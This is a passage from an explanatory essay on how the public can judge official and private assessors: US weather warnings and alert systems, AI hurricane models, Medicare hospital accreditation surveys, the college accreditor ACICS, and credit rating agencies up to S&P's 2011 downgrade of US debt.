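Rick Santorum, a Republican senator from AccuWeather's home state of Pennsylvania, tried to restore the boundary by law in April 2005. Observers found his National Weather Service Duties Act unclear, but most thought it would stop the service from giving its data and forecasts to the public, apart from severe weather alerts. Critics objected that people would have to pay for information they had already funded. No other senator sponsored the bill, and it died in committee. Smith, who founded a forecasting company and later worked for AccuWeather, still defends the bill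 in *The Future of NOAA and the National Weather Service, Part II*. He argues that the service had been dabbling in work for electric utilities and other industries, and that the bill would have strengthened it by focusing it on extreme weather and the general public.

If the critics read the bill correctly, it could also have weakened public trust in the warnings it left alone. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but most people see a tornado warning tested only a few times in their lives. A service that issued only emergency warnings would give the public very little track record to judge it by. That record is already hard to judge, because most people get their forecasts from apps and television and may not know which parts come from the government.

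### Who can set off a public alert

Anyone in the United States may publish a forecast or a storm warning without a licence, but passing off a forecast as the government's is a crime. Smith's *Washington Post's Article on the Business of Weather* corrects a journalist who had called NOAA the only authorised issuer of severe weather warnings.

Making every phone in a county sound an alarm is another matter. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the network that does this, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System. An alert travels through it in these steps:

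1. An organisation becomes an "alerting authority". According to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*, federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments are eligible, and other public or private bodies may be, depending on their public safety mission. A county would normally consult its state's representative, put its staff through FEMA training, and sign an agreement with the agency.
2. An official at that authority decides that an event justifies an alert. FEMA leaves this to local judgement. The official then enters the message and the area it covers into approved software.
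3. FEMA's system checks that the message comes from an authorised sender. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* explains, it then distributes that single message to many networks at once.
4. Radio and television stations interrupt their programmes through the Emergency Alert System. They must carry a national alert, but have more choice about local and weather alerts.
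5. Wireless companies send the alert to phones in the area. They take part voluntarily, FEMA notes, but most of them do. Phone owners can switch off most kinds of alert, though not national ones.

The Weather Service sends its own tornado and flood warnings through this system. AccuWeather can warn everyone who has its app, but it cannot set off the government's alarm on anyone else's phone. The law also bars broadcasters from using the alert tones except in real emergencies, tests and approved public information campaigns. In 2019, ABC paid $395,000 after a late-night comedy show imitated the tones.

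Legal authority over the alert network determines whose warnings reach people who are not looking for them, including most people in the middle of the night. That authority does not make people believe the warnings.

### One official voice

The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, encourages countries to treat their national weather service as the authoritative source of public warnings, mainly because people who hear conflicting warnings may lose time deciding which to believe, or do nothing. A national service also has a duty to warn everybody, including people no company would gain by serving, and it answers to the government if it fails.

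The US service cited the same fear of confusion in 1991. A critic of the draft policy said that if a "single official voice" meant limits on private warnings, the policy would seriously infringe freedom of speech. The service replied that companies could comment on its warnings and give advice, as long as the public could tell the difference. Some countries go further, such as South Africa, where a 2013 law makes it an offence to issue a severe weather warning without the national service's written permission.

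The official forecaster may be wrong, as the Weather Bureau was before the Galveston hurricane, and an official channel spreads mistakes as efficiently as good warnings. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile. The network could verify only that the sender had permission to issue alerts. It took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

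Myers told the senators about a private warning that he credits with saving 88 lives. On the evening of 5 February 2008, 88 people were at work in a Caterpillar factory in Oxford, Mississippi. No government tornado warning covered the site, but AccuWeather warned the factory 21 minutes before a tornado tore it apart.

Smith makes a similar claim about the tornado that killed 161 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. He led AccuWeather's storm warning group at the time, and says it served its clients well while the government "completely botched" its warnings. The government did warn Joplin, about 17 minutes before the tornado touched down. Many residents waited for a further sign before taking shelter, partly because they had heard sirens so often. So even if Smith is right about the quality of the forecasts, some of the deaths may have had more to do with how people responded to the warnings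 than with how good the warnings were.

The writer Michael Lewis asked why AccuWeather had not telephoned the Weather Service if it knew what was coming. Smith answers that his team could not have known the service was about to fail, and was too busy with other storms to monitor the service. That is a fair defence of the people on duty, but it also shows that an excellent private warning can do nothing for a neighbour who has not paid for it.

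Smith asks why storm warnings should come from a single source when people can choose their own doctor. Mary Glackin, a former senior NOAA official who was about to lead the AMS, told the *Washington Post* that she did not think citizens would trust a warning from AccuWeather as they trust one from the Weather Service. But two weeks later, *In Celebration*, an essay she wrote with AccuWeather's founder, Myers, said that a passing comment had been taken out of context. The essay praises the custom warnings that companies sell, and leaves public warnings with the government and their delivery largely with companies.

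The doctor comparison works better for hurricanes than for tornadoes. A patient usually has time for a second opinion, and so does a family with four days to decide whether to leave the coast. A second forecast from different people using different methods gives that family useful evidence. Someone with ten minutes to reach a cellar before a tornado gains little from comparing forecasters, and the delay could kill them.

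### Storm names and a marked map

In October 2012 the Weather Channel, a private television network, announced that it would name winter storms, much as the Hurricane Center names hurricanes. The channel said that names would help people follow a storm and prepare for it. The Weather Service refused to use the names. It explained that a winter storm's effects vary from place to place, and that such storms can weaken and re-form, making it hard to tell where one ends and another begins. Joel Myers of AccuWeather sided with the government and accused his competitor of confusing publicity with science.

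No law reserved storm names for the government, so the Weather Channel kept naming storms. A name makes a storm sound serious, and the network earns money when people watch, which is a reason to be wary of its choices but not of naming storms in general. In 2015 the British and Irish state weather services began naming storms and tied the names to their own warnings, so the public did not have to reconcile two scales of danger.

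A worse conflict began inside the government on 1 September 2019, when President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was one of the states likely to be hit harder than expected by Hurricane Dorian. Worried people contacted the Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, which soon posted, correctly, that the state would see no impacts because the storm would stay too far east. Three days later Trump showed reporters an official forecast map on which someone had extended the danger area into Alabama with a black marker. On 6 September NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not fit the forecast probabilities.

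The criticism had a small technical basis, because earlier forecasts had given part of Alabama a low but nonzero chance of tropical-storm winds. But the people contacting Birmingham wanted to know whether to prepare, and a hedged answer would have misled far more of them than a plain one.

The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the Birmingham forecasters had been answering the public and had not known about the president's message. The inspector general also found that the department had pushed NOAA into issuing the statement while the hurricane was still off the coast, and said this showed poor judgement and could damage public trust in the agency's science. A separate panel found that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and a senior communications official had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. Jacobs became NOAA's administrator in 2025.

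Both statements were official, so people could not choose between them by listening to the official source, but they could use Goldman's other kinds of evidence. The local forecasters had signed their work, had nothing to gain by contradicting a president, and had made a prediction that everyone in Alabama could check within days. The later statement was anonymous and suited the people who had demanded it.

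### Hurricane Beryl and the claims of better accuracy

On 27 June 2024, AccuWeather published a forecast track for a cluster of Atlantic storms that had not yet become a hurricane. The company expected it to reach Category 2, on a scale of five, in the Caribbean the following week, and said it could grow stronger. Users of the social network X attached a note saying that official hurricane forecasts come from the National Hurricane Center, part of the Weather Service, and that AccuWeather had "very little" data behind its track. The storm became Hurricane Beryl and reached Category 5. According to AccuWeather (2024), the note stayed up for six days and created confusion that put lives at risk.

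AccuWeather was right about Beryl, and the note wrongly treated an unofficial forecast as a baseless one. It is less clear whether the company showed more skill than the government. The National Hurricane Center had already put the chance of development at 60 per cent, and raised it that evening. It published its first track at five the next afternoon. The delay was partly due to the Center's rules. Even under its 2025 rules, the Center issues a full forecast for a system that has not yet developed only if it could affect land within 72 hours, and Beryl did not reach the Windward Islands until about four days after AccuWeather's first map.

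A forecaster with looser rules for issuing a forecast will often issue one first. Suppose a company drew a track for every system with a 60 per cent chance of developing. It would beat the Hurricane Center each time a storm formed, but about four in ten of its tracks would be for storms that never formed. To judge AccuWeather's early tracks, an outsider would need a complete list of them, including the failures.

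The company says it gives better or earlier notice of severe weather than other sources more than 100 times a year. It says its forecast track for Beryl was 12 per cent more accurate than the Hurricane Center's, and its wind forecasts 8 per cent more accurate. It chose the storm and calculated both scores itself. Myers also told the senators, quoting a congressional report, that AccuWeather had predicted where Hurricane Katrina would make landfall in 2005 nearly 12 hours before the Hurricane Center issued its first warning. This compares a forecast with a warning, and the Hurricane Center publishes forecast tracks well before it warns any stretch of coast.

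Smith tells sceptics to look up their own postcode on ForecastAdvisor, a website that compares everyday forecasts from several providers. This is a much better test than a company's list of its successes because it also counts failures. ForecastWatch, the business behind the site, has also published worldwide comparisons that rank The Weather Company, one of AccuWeather's competitors, first overall. The Weather Company commissioned those comparisons, so AccuWeather's customers could reasonably question ForecastWatch's independence, though its results may well be right.

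Tornado warnings are even harder to compare. Smith says that the Weather Service regularly met its accuracy goal of 73 per cent from 2007 to 2012 and has not met it since. If the figure is the share of tornadoes that the service warned of in advance, it leaves out false alarms, which the service has also tried to reduce. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings will usually miss more tornadoes, so the figure may fall because of a higher threshold for warning, as the scores for Finley's forecasts illustrated. Smith's claim that private warnings are more accurate rests on the companies' own statistics. Those statistics also cover a different task, since a company warns its own clients at known sites while the government has to warn everyone.

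### Fewer forecasters, better models

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the Weather Service's staff through dismissals, buyouts and early retirements. Within months the service had lost more than 500 people, over a tenth of its staff. Some local offices could no longer cover the night shift, and several launched fewer of the weather balloons that measure the upper air. That summer the administration allowed the service to hire up to 450 people, but its budget proposal for 2026 included closing NOAA's research division.

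Floods in central Texas that July killed more than 130 people and set off a national debate over the cuts. The local Weather Service office had extra forecasters on duty that night and issued flood warnings hours before the worst flooding. But the post of the meteorologist who worked with local officials was vacant. It is hard to know whether filling it would have saved anyone. If the vacancy mattered, it was because it affected how people responded to the forecast, which accuracy scores don't measure.

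CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) summarises the Hurricane Center's review of its 2025 season, in which three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5. The Center's Atlantic track forecasts beat their 2020–2024 average at every range, but its forecasts of storm strength got worse. The track results are weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because the Center also gained a new source of help that year.

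Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released an experimental hurricane model in June 2025. It learned from past weather, including about 45 years of tropical cyclone records, and runs much faster than conventional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics on a supercomputer. Krick also based his forecasts on old weather maps, but outsiders have scored every forecast from Google's model for two seasons, not just the memorable ones, which gives people better evidence for deciding whether to trust it.

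Google's hurricane model had an average error of 165 nautical miles in its five-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, against 360 for the US government's main global model, according to Slashdot's *Google's New Hurricane Model Was Breathtakingly Good This Season*. It also regularly beat the official forecast, a harder benchmark because human experts make it after comparing many models. *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that Google's model also led the preliminary 2025 rankings for forecasting storm strength in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

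Google's model has kept its lead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in 2026 up to 6 September, the model predicted storm tracks more accurately than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, and more accurately than the Hurricane Center's own forecasts. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, who has no obvious reason to favour Google over his old office. Google DeepMind (2026) puts the gain at about a day, so the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

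An AI model that does well at one task may do badly at another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, also ran an AI model in 2025, and it too beat the official track forecasts. But Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) found that it had essentially no skill at predicting how strong a storm would be. A coastal town that trusted the model's strength forecasts because its track forecasts had been accurate could have prepared for a weaker or stronger storm than the one that hit.

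Google has not tried to compete with official warnings, as AccuWeather sometimes has. Its engineers built the model with scientists from the Hurricane Center and Colorado State University, according to Michigan Public (2025). In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the Hurricane Center tested AI tools with its partners before using any of them for real decisions, and began to treat them as guidance during the 2025 season. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica that October, Google's model predicted that it would strengthen rapidly and hit the island, and the Hurricane Center used that prediction in its official forecast. To make a forecast, the model still needs an accurate picture of current weather, and governments collect most of the observations for it, some with balloons.

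## Governments that recheck private accreditors: hospitals and colleges since 1965

A patient cannot easily tell whether a hospital sterilises its instruments properly. The US government has mostly left that judgement to private accreditors, and has sometimes sent a second team of inspectors to check the accreditors' findings.

The arrangement dates from 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Under the law, a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission, a private non-profit, would count as meeting Medicare's health and safety requirements. Such a hospital has "deemed status". Congress also barred federal officials from setting higher standards than the Commission's, out of deference to the profession's expertise, according to *Medicare* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes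 for Congress. The Commission later said that it had never asked for the role and had not known Congress was writing it into the law.

By 2002 the Commission accredited 82 per cent of the hospitals in Medicare, and those hospitals received about $98 billion a year from the programme for inpatient care. Associations of hospitals, doctors and dentists chose 21 of the Commission's 29 board members. Hospitals also paid the Commission fees, which gave it a reason not to upset them.

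In 1972, Congress lifted the ban on higher standards and told the government to check the Commission's work and report the results every year.

### How a second inspection works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, checks an accreditor with a validation survey, a second inspection of a hospital that the accreditor has just examined. Until 2020 it worked like this:

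1. Each month the accreditor told CMS which hospitals it was about to inspect, and CMS picked a sample of them.
2. Within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, a state agency inspected the whole hospital again, without knowing what the accreditor had found.
3. CMS experts compared the two reports. For each serious deficiency that the state found, they asked whether the accreditor had reported something comparable. If it had not, they asked whether the problem had probably existed when the accreditor visited.
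4. CMS divided the number of hospitals where the accreditor had missed a serious deficiency by the number of hospitals in the sample. The result is the disparity rate.

A deficiency is "serious" if the hospital fails one of Medicare's conditions of participation, which cover matters such as nursing, infection control and building safety.

For most accreditors, a disparity rate of 20 per cent or more triggered a review that could end their power to grant deemed status. A CMS official told GAO that the agency had picked 20 per cent because it thought Congress would accept that figure, not because of any evidence. CMS could not take this power away from the Commission's hospital programme, because Congress had granted it.

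### The 2004 study

GAO examined the results for 500 hospitals that state agencies had reinspected in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The states found serious deficiencies in 157 of them, or 31 per cent. The Commission had missed the problem in 123 of those 157, so its miss rate was

123 / 157 = 0.78.

The disparity rate uses the same 123 hospitals but divides them by the whole sample:

123 / 500 = 0.25.

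It was above 20 per cent in each of the three years.

The disparity rate equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of hospitals in which state inspectors found serious deficiencies (0.78 × 0.31 is about 0.25). An accreditor can therefore get a low disparity rate either by inspecting well or by accrediting hospitals where state inspectors seldom find serious deficiencies. In GAO's example, 14 of 79 sampled hospitals have serious deficiencies. An accreditor that missed all 14 would have a disparity rate of 18 per cent, which CMS would consider acceptable.

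State inspectors varied widely in how often they found serious deficiencies. Those in California, Illinois and Ohio found them in more than 45 per cent of their surveys, those in Florida and New York in less than 10 per cent, and those in Louisiana in none. If inspectors in every state had found them as rarely as Florida's did, the Commission could have passed CMS's test without finding any.

### The Commission's replies

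The Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the most important fact was the hospitals' compliance with 98 per cent of Medicare's requirements. The figure is correct, since the states checked about 11,000 conditions across the 500 hospitals and found 241 failures. But because failures were so rare, an accreditor that inspected no hospitals and passed them all on every condition would also have agreed with the states about 98 per cent of the time. John Finley's tornado forecasts were similarly 96.6 per cent correct because tornadoes are rare.

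A better objection was that GAO had left out the deficiencies that the Commission found and the states did not. Some of these were probably successes for the Commission, because the hospital had fixed the problem before the state inspectors arrived. The Commission pointed out that if it got hospitals to fix nearly every deficiency, the few left would all be ones it had missed, and its miss rate would approach 100 per cent.

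This is a real flaw in the miss rate, and nobody published the figures needed to correct it. The Commission found serious deficiencies in 34 of the 157 hospitals and missed them in 123. To have caught as many such hospitals as it missed, it would have needed another 89 where it found serious deficiencies and the hospital fixed them all within 60 days. Even then, 123 hospitals would have had serious deficiencies soon after an inspection that did not identify them.

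The Commission also blamed timing, since a hospital can deteriorate between two visits. CMS's experts had already tried to exclude such cases, though they had no written rules for this. Timing cannot explain much of what the states found. At one Alabama hospital, several exits had no emergency lighting, and nobody had done the required annual inspections of the fire alarms, extinguishers and sprinklers. Those problems are unlikely to have started in the previous two months.

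Differences in standards explain more. Of the 167 missed deficiencies, 87 concerned the physical environment, mostly fire safety. State inspectors used the 1985 edition of the fire code, while the Commission used a newer one. The Commission also let hospitals assess their own fire safety and write plans to correct any problems. If a hospital was keeping to an approved plan, the Commission's inspectors did not record the remaining problems as deficiencies. So the Commission may have known about some of the "missed" fire hazards and decided to tolerate them for a while, which would be a disagreement with state inspectors about acceptable risk.

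Even excluding every disagreement about buildings, the Commission missed 80 of the 134 serious deficiencies, or 60 per cent, that the states found in the care of patients and the running of hospitals. In one case, staff at a Texas hospital were not preparing and giving drugs as the law required. The Commission's replies therefore explain part of the gap, but a large part remains unexplained.

The state inspectors may also have been wrong. In 1979 GAO had found that their inspections were less reliable than the Commission's and missed many significant deficiencies. But an inspector who documents an unlit exit gives better evidence than one who reports nothing wrong. If the states were also missing problems, the true number of deficient hospitals was probably higher than 157. The Commission's defence would be stronger if state inspectors had rated trivial faults as serious, which is possible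 in some states because the inspectors varied widely.

GAO warned that its percentages applied only to the 500 hospitals, because CMS had not sampled in a way that allowed conclusions about all accredited hospitals. Before the study came out, CMS had also cut its yearly target for checks from about 5 per cent of accredited hospitals to about 1 per cent for fiscal year 2003. GAO calculated that this would widen the margin of error from 6 percentage points to more than 11. CMS replied to GAO that it would seek to increase the sample.

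Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Pete Stark had requested the study. *News Conference with Rep. Pete Stark of California* (2004) records that they released it together with a bill. The Commission called GAO's statistics "inflammatory" but did not object to CMS having the same power over it that CMS had over other accreditors. Congress ended the Commission's special status in 2008.

### From rechecking hospitals to watching inspectors

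More oversight did not make the two sets of inspectors agree more. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) contains the last results from traditional validation surveys, which CMS suspended in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. By then several accreditors were competing with the Commission, and the later figures below combine them all.

| | Reinspected | State found serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed | Miss rate | Disparity rate |
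|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 78% | 25% |
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 88% | 42% |
| Hospitals, part of 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 95% | 45% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 8% |

In 2019 the disparity rate was 8 per cent for accreditors of home health agencies, which treat patients in their own homes, and 42 per cent for hospital accreditors. Yet both groups missed exactly seven in every eight of the cases of serious deficiencies that state inspectors found. The home health rate was lower only because the inspectors found far fewer such cases at those agencies, partly because there was no building to inspect.

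The hospital figures are less precise than they look. If the 2019 sample was roughly random, chance alone could have moved its disparity rate by about ten percentage points either way. CMS also counts a hospital as "missed" even if the accreditor finds four of its five serious deficiencies. In 2020 the Commission's disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals was 100 per cent, although it had reported some of the same problems as the states at all five in the sample.

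CMS also offers a weaker excuse, suggesting that small samples tend to produce high disparity rates. Its example cuts a sample from 77 hospitals to 38 but keeps the number of misses at 12, when half as many inspections should turn up about half as many misses. A smaller sample makes the rate less certain but doesn't tend to raise it.

In June 2026 the agency gave up the second inspection altogether. Under CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), which takes effect in June 2027, government observers will accompany the accreditor's inspectors. The observers will count how many of Medicare's conditions the inspectors should have examined and how many they did. If the inspectors examined 75 of the 100 conditions they should have, the new "process disparity rate" is 25 per cent. An accreditor that falls short will have to submit a correction plan within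 ten business days. The plan will be public, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*.

Accreditors and hospitals had good reasons to want the change. Two full inspections within 60 days are a burden, and an observer sees the hospital on the same day as the accreditor, which avoids disputes about timing. Observers can also learn why inspectors miss things. In a pilot in 2018 and 2019, they saw some accreditors work through yes-or-no checklists and keep to a rigid timetable whatever they found. These accreditors may also have accepted a hospital's word without checking it.

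But the new rate measures only whether inspectors looked for problems, not whether they noticed them. It averaged 10 per cent in the pilot's 11 hospital inspections, compared with 42 per cent on the old measure in 2019. Because only the measure had changed, anyone comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that accreditors had improved fourfold. Inspectors may also work more carefully when watched, as GAO found with nursing home inspectors in 1999. CMS says it found no sign in its pilots that accreditors sent their best teams, but ordinary teams may have made a special effort. States will still investigate complaints about particular hospitals, but complaints do not come from a representative sample.

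The 2026 rule also makes accreditors adopt the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standard, though they may add stricter requirements. Accreditors' inspectors must take the same training as state inspectors (CMS, 2026). Shared wording and training should reduce disputes over what a requirement means. They also make agreement between accreditors and state inspectors weaker evidence that a hospital is safe, because both will share any gaps in the standard and the training.

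Those gaps may be large. The Commission told GAO in 2004 that Medicare's conditions had not been fully updated since 1986, and that more than 100 of the Commission's standards had no Medicare equivalent. If a hazard is missing from the list that both inspectors use, the disparity rate for that hazard will be zero, however many patients it harms. A second inspection can show that the first inspector overlooked something on the list, but finding what the list leaves out requires comparing inspection results with patient outcomes, such as infection and death rates.

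### Selling advice to the hospitals they judge

Some accreditors also sell consulting. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) examined the Commission's relationship with Joint Commission Resources, a non-profit affiliate set up in 1986 to advise hospitals. CMS worries that one part of an organisation may earn money by helping a hospital pass an inspection that another part carries out. Accreditors said internal firewalls kept the two apart, but CMS doubted these were enough.

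The agency began investigating after the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 on safety problems at three accredited hospitals. CMS had expelled two of them from Medicare, but their accreditor, which also sold consulting, had left their accreditation unchanged. Expulsion is the government's most severe sanction, and CMS used it on only 58 accredited facilities of all kinds between January 2015 and September 2023. CMS thinks most patients associate quality with an accreditor's seal rather than with Medicare's approval.

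The 2026 rule bars accreditors from selling consulting, including mock inspections, to a facility before they first inspect it and during the last 12 months of its accreditation, which usually lasts three years. ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), a summary by one of the accreditors, adds that accreditors may not sell advice in response to a complaint they have received about a facility. Hospitals can still hire outside consultants at any time. Accreditors can still sell advice to hospitals they will later judge during roughly the first two years of each cycle, so the rule limits the conflict of interest without removing it.

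### The college accreditor that lost recognition twice

Similarly, students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges approved by an accreditor that the Department of Education recognises. But the department has no routine equivalent of the validation survey. It mainly reviews an accreditor's standards and procedures, with advice from its own career staff and an outside committee, so it may not learn that an accreditor has been too lenient until a college fails.

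The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was a non-profit that mostly accredited for-profit career colleges. It had approved many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a chain that collapsed in 2015 after government agencies accused it of inflating its graduates' job-placement rates. ACICS had also approved ITT Technical Institute, which closed in September 2016 after the U.S. Department of Education stopped it from enrolling new students with federal aid.

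In June 2016 the department's career staff recommended ending ACICS's recognition, and the advisory committee agreed by ten votes to three. The department withdrew recognition that September, and in December John King, President Obama's education secretary, rejected ACICS's appeal. About 240 colleges then had to look for another accreditor.

ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge ruled that King had failed to consider relevant evidence, including about 36,000 pages that ACICS had submitted. The judge sent the case back to the department without deciding whether ACICS was a competent accreditor.

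Betsy DeVos, by then President Trump's education secretary, restored ACICS's recognition temporarily in April 2018 and fully in November. Her adviser on the case, Diane Auer Jones, had concluded that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria in dispute and could meet the other two within a year. Career staff had been much more critical in a draft review of a separate application, finding that ACICS failed 57 criteria. The draft, which became public that June, was written before ACICS had a chance to respond.

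Education Corporation of America, a college chain with about 20,000 students, shut down two weeks after the November decision and one day after ACICS suspended its accreditation. Critics could point to another failed chain that ACICS had approved, while defenders could say that ACICS had acted this time.

In 2020 *USA Today* reported that it had found no sign of students or teachers at Reagan National University in South Dakota, which ACICS had accredited. This was more damaging than a dispute over paperwork because people could understand the problem without knowing anything about education. The following year career staff again recommended ending ACICS's recognition, and the committee agreed by eleven votes to one. An official in the Biden administration withdrew recognition in June 2021, and the department rejected ACICS's final appeal in August 2022.

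Changes in the evidence only partly explain the reversals. King had left out material that DeVos's department considered, and nobody in 2018 knew about Reagan National. But career staff reached an unfavourable view in 2016, 2018 and 2021, while the final decision went against ACICS under two Democratic presidents and in its favour under a Republican one. Part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, since the department may give a failing accreditor time to improve, and ending recognition can disrupt students' education. An outsider who wanted to know whether ACICS was competent would have done better to rely on the staff's findings than on the official decision.

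The department's reviews also have a limit similar to that of the hospital surveys. Federal law bars the education secretary from dictating the standards accreditors use to judge student achievement. Reviewers can show that an accreditor fails to enforce its own standards, but they have more trouble acting against one that enforces standards that are too low.

In 2026 the second Trump administration proposed new rules for college accreditors. CHEA (2026), an association concerned with college accreditation, reports that the rules would stop accreditors from sharing staff, offices and other resources with related trade associations. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Posts College Accreditation Overhaul Plan* (2026) says the White House sees accreditation as a way to make colleges comply with its political priorities, including what it considers ideological diversity. If the department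 began to judge accreditors on that basis, students could infer less about a college's quality from the department's recognition of its accreditor. The rules would also let new accreditors apply for recognition without first operating for two years, so they could apply before anyone could see how the colleges they approve turn out.

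## Who pays the assessor: credit ratings, product certifiers and a field experiment, 1975 to 2021

Most hospital and college accreditors are non-profits. US regulators have also given legal weight to bond ratings from for-profit companies, and in 2011 one of those companies downgraded the US government's debt.

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch start their scales at AAA, followed by AA+, AA and so on. Bonds in the upper part of the scale are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative". According to Conversable Economist's *Where Did S&P Get Its Power*, ratings gained official force in the 1930s, when regulators wanted banks to hold only safe bonds, so they barred banks from buying speculative ones and let the rating companies decide which those were.

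In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted to use credit ratings in its capital rules for stockbrokers. It had to specify whose ratings counted, because otherwise a broker could have bought an AAA rating from anybody. It created a category called the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and put the three established companies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, in it.

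White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, blames much of what followed on regulators' reliance on these firms. Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted only four more, and mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC never published its criteria or explained a refusal. Financial institutions had little use for a rating that didn't count under the rules, so bond issuers had little reason to pay for one. The SEC meant to recognise firms the market already trusted, but this made it hard for other firms to earn that trust.

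Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge bond issuers instead. White's explanations include the photocopier, which let investors copy manuals instead of buying them, and the regulations, which left many issuers needing a rating. Being paid by the parties they assessed gave the agencies a conflict of interest. For about three decades, concern for their reputations seems to have kept it in check, since no single company or city brought an agency enough business to justify risking a scandal.

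The agencies' most notorious mistakes in those years came from changing ratings too slowly. In 2001 all three still rated the energy company Enron investment grade five days before it declared bankruptcy. White notes that ratings were just as slow to change in the 1930s, when investors were paying, so issuers' money cannot fully explain the delays. Many investors like stable ratings, because each change may force them to buy or sell. A manager at a regulated bank may even like an inflated rating, since a risky bond pays more interest and the rating makes it count as safe.

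### Mortgage securities

The conflict became much worse when the agencies began rating securities that banks assembled from risky home loans. An investment bank pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the pool in slices. The junior slices took the first losses, so the senior ones could be fairly safe even if many borrowers defaulted. Their safety depended on how many defaulted at once, and the agencies had almost no experience of that.

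A high rating on these slices reduced the capital that US banks were legally required to hold against them. Banks needed capital equal to 4 per cent of the value of ordinary mortgages, but only 1.6 per cent for mortgage securities rated AA or better. With $4 million of capital, a bank could therefore hold $100 million of mortgages or $250 million of highly rated slices.

Only a few investment banks assembled such securities, and in huge volumes. A bank that disliked a rating could threaten to take all its business to another agency. The agencies also advised the banks on which mixtures of loans would earn which ratings, so they were judging products they had helped to design. In 2007, Moody's lost market share after it tightened its standards for a similar product, securities backed by commercial mortgages.

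By June 2009, 63 per cent of the ordinary home-mortgage securities that S&P rated AAA when they were issued from 2005 to 2007 had lost that rating, and 52 per cent had fallen below investment grade. For collateralized debt obligations, which are more complex, the figures were 90 and 80 per cent.

Those figures show that the ratings were bad, but not that the method of payment was the cause, since many investors who did their own research also misjudged the housing market. Better evidence comes from companies that two agencies rated at the same time, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia, who found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

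It is hard to tell whether investors believe ratings. Moody's points out that for 80 years, bonds with lower ratings have defaulted more often. White replies that the agencies could have achieved the same record by copying the market, which already demands higher interest from riskier borrowers. Bond prices move when an agency changes a rating, but that may be because the change affects which bonds regulated institutions may hold. A downgrade that did not affect what those institutions may hold would help separate investors' belief in a rating from its legal effects.

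### The downgrade of the United States

S&P made such a downgrade on Friday 5 August 2011, when it lowered the US government's long-term rating from AAA to AA+. Congress had fought all summer over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, and had raised it on 2 August as part of a law to cut spending. S&P's statement, printed in full in CBS News' *S & P statement on U.S. debt downgrade* (2011), gave two main reasons: the cuts were too small to stop government debt from growing faster than the economy, and the threat of default had become a political bargaining chip.

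S&P had shown the Treasury a draft that afternoon, and officials found a mistake in it. John Bellows, in *Standard and Poor's calamitous US$ 2 trillion mistake*, gives the Treasury's account, which runs as follows:

1. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the new law would save $2.1 trillion over ten years. It was comparing the law with a forecast in which certain spending grew with inflation, at about 2.5 per cent a year.
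2. S&P subtracted the same $2.1 trillion from a different forecast, in which that spending grew with the economy, at just under 5 per cent a year.
3. Compared with this higher forecast, the law would save more than $4 trillion. S&P had therefore overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion.

S&P corrected its figures and announced the downgrade that evening anyway. The next day, Standard & Poor's (2011) published both sets of projections.

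| US government debt | S&P's draft | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $14.7 trillion (81% of GDP) | $14.5 trillion (79%) |
| 2021 | $22.1 trillion (93%) | $20.1 trillion (85%) |

S&P said it rates governments mainly on the next three to five years, over which the correction made little difference. Inquirer's *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade* reports that John Chambers, the agency's head of sovereign ratings, told CNN that S&P agreed with the Treasury about the starting point. But S&P called the correction a "change of assumptions". Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011) also argued that this was not a mathematical error.

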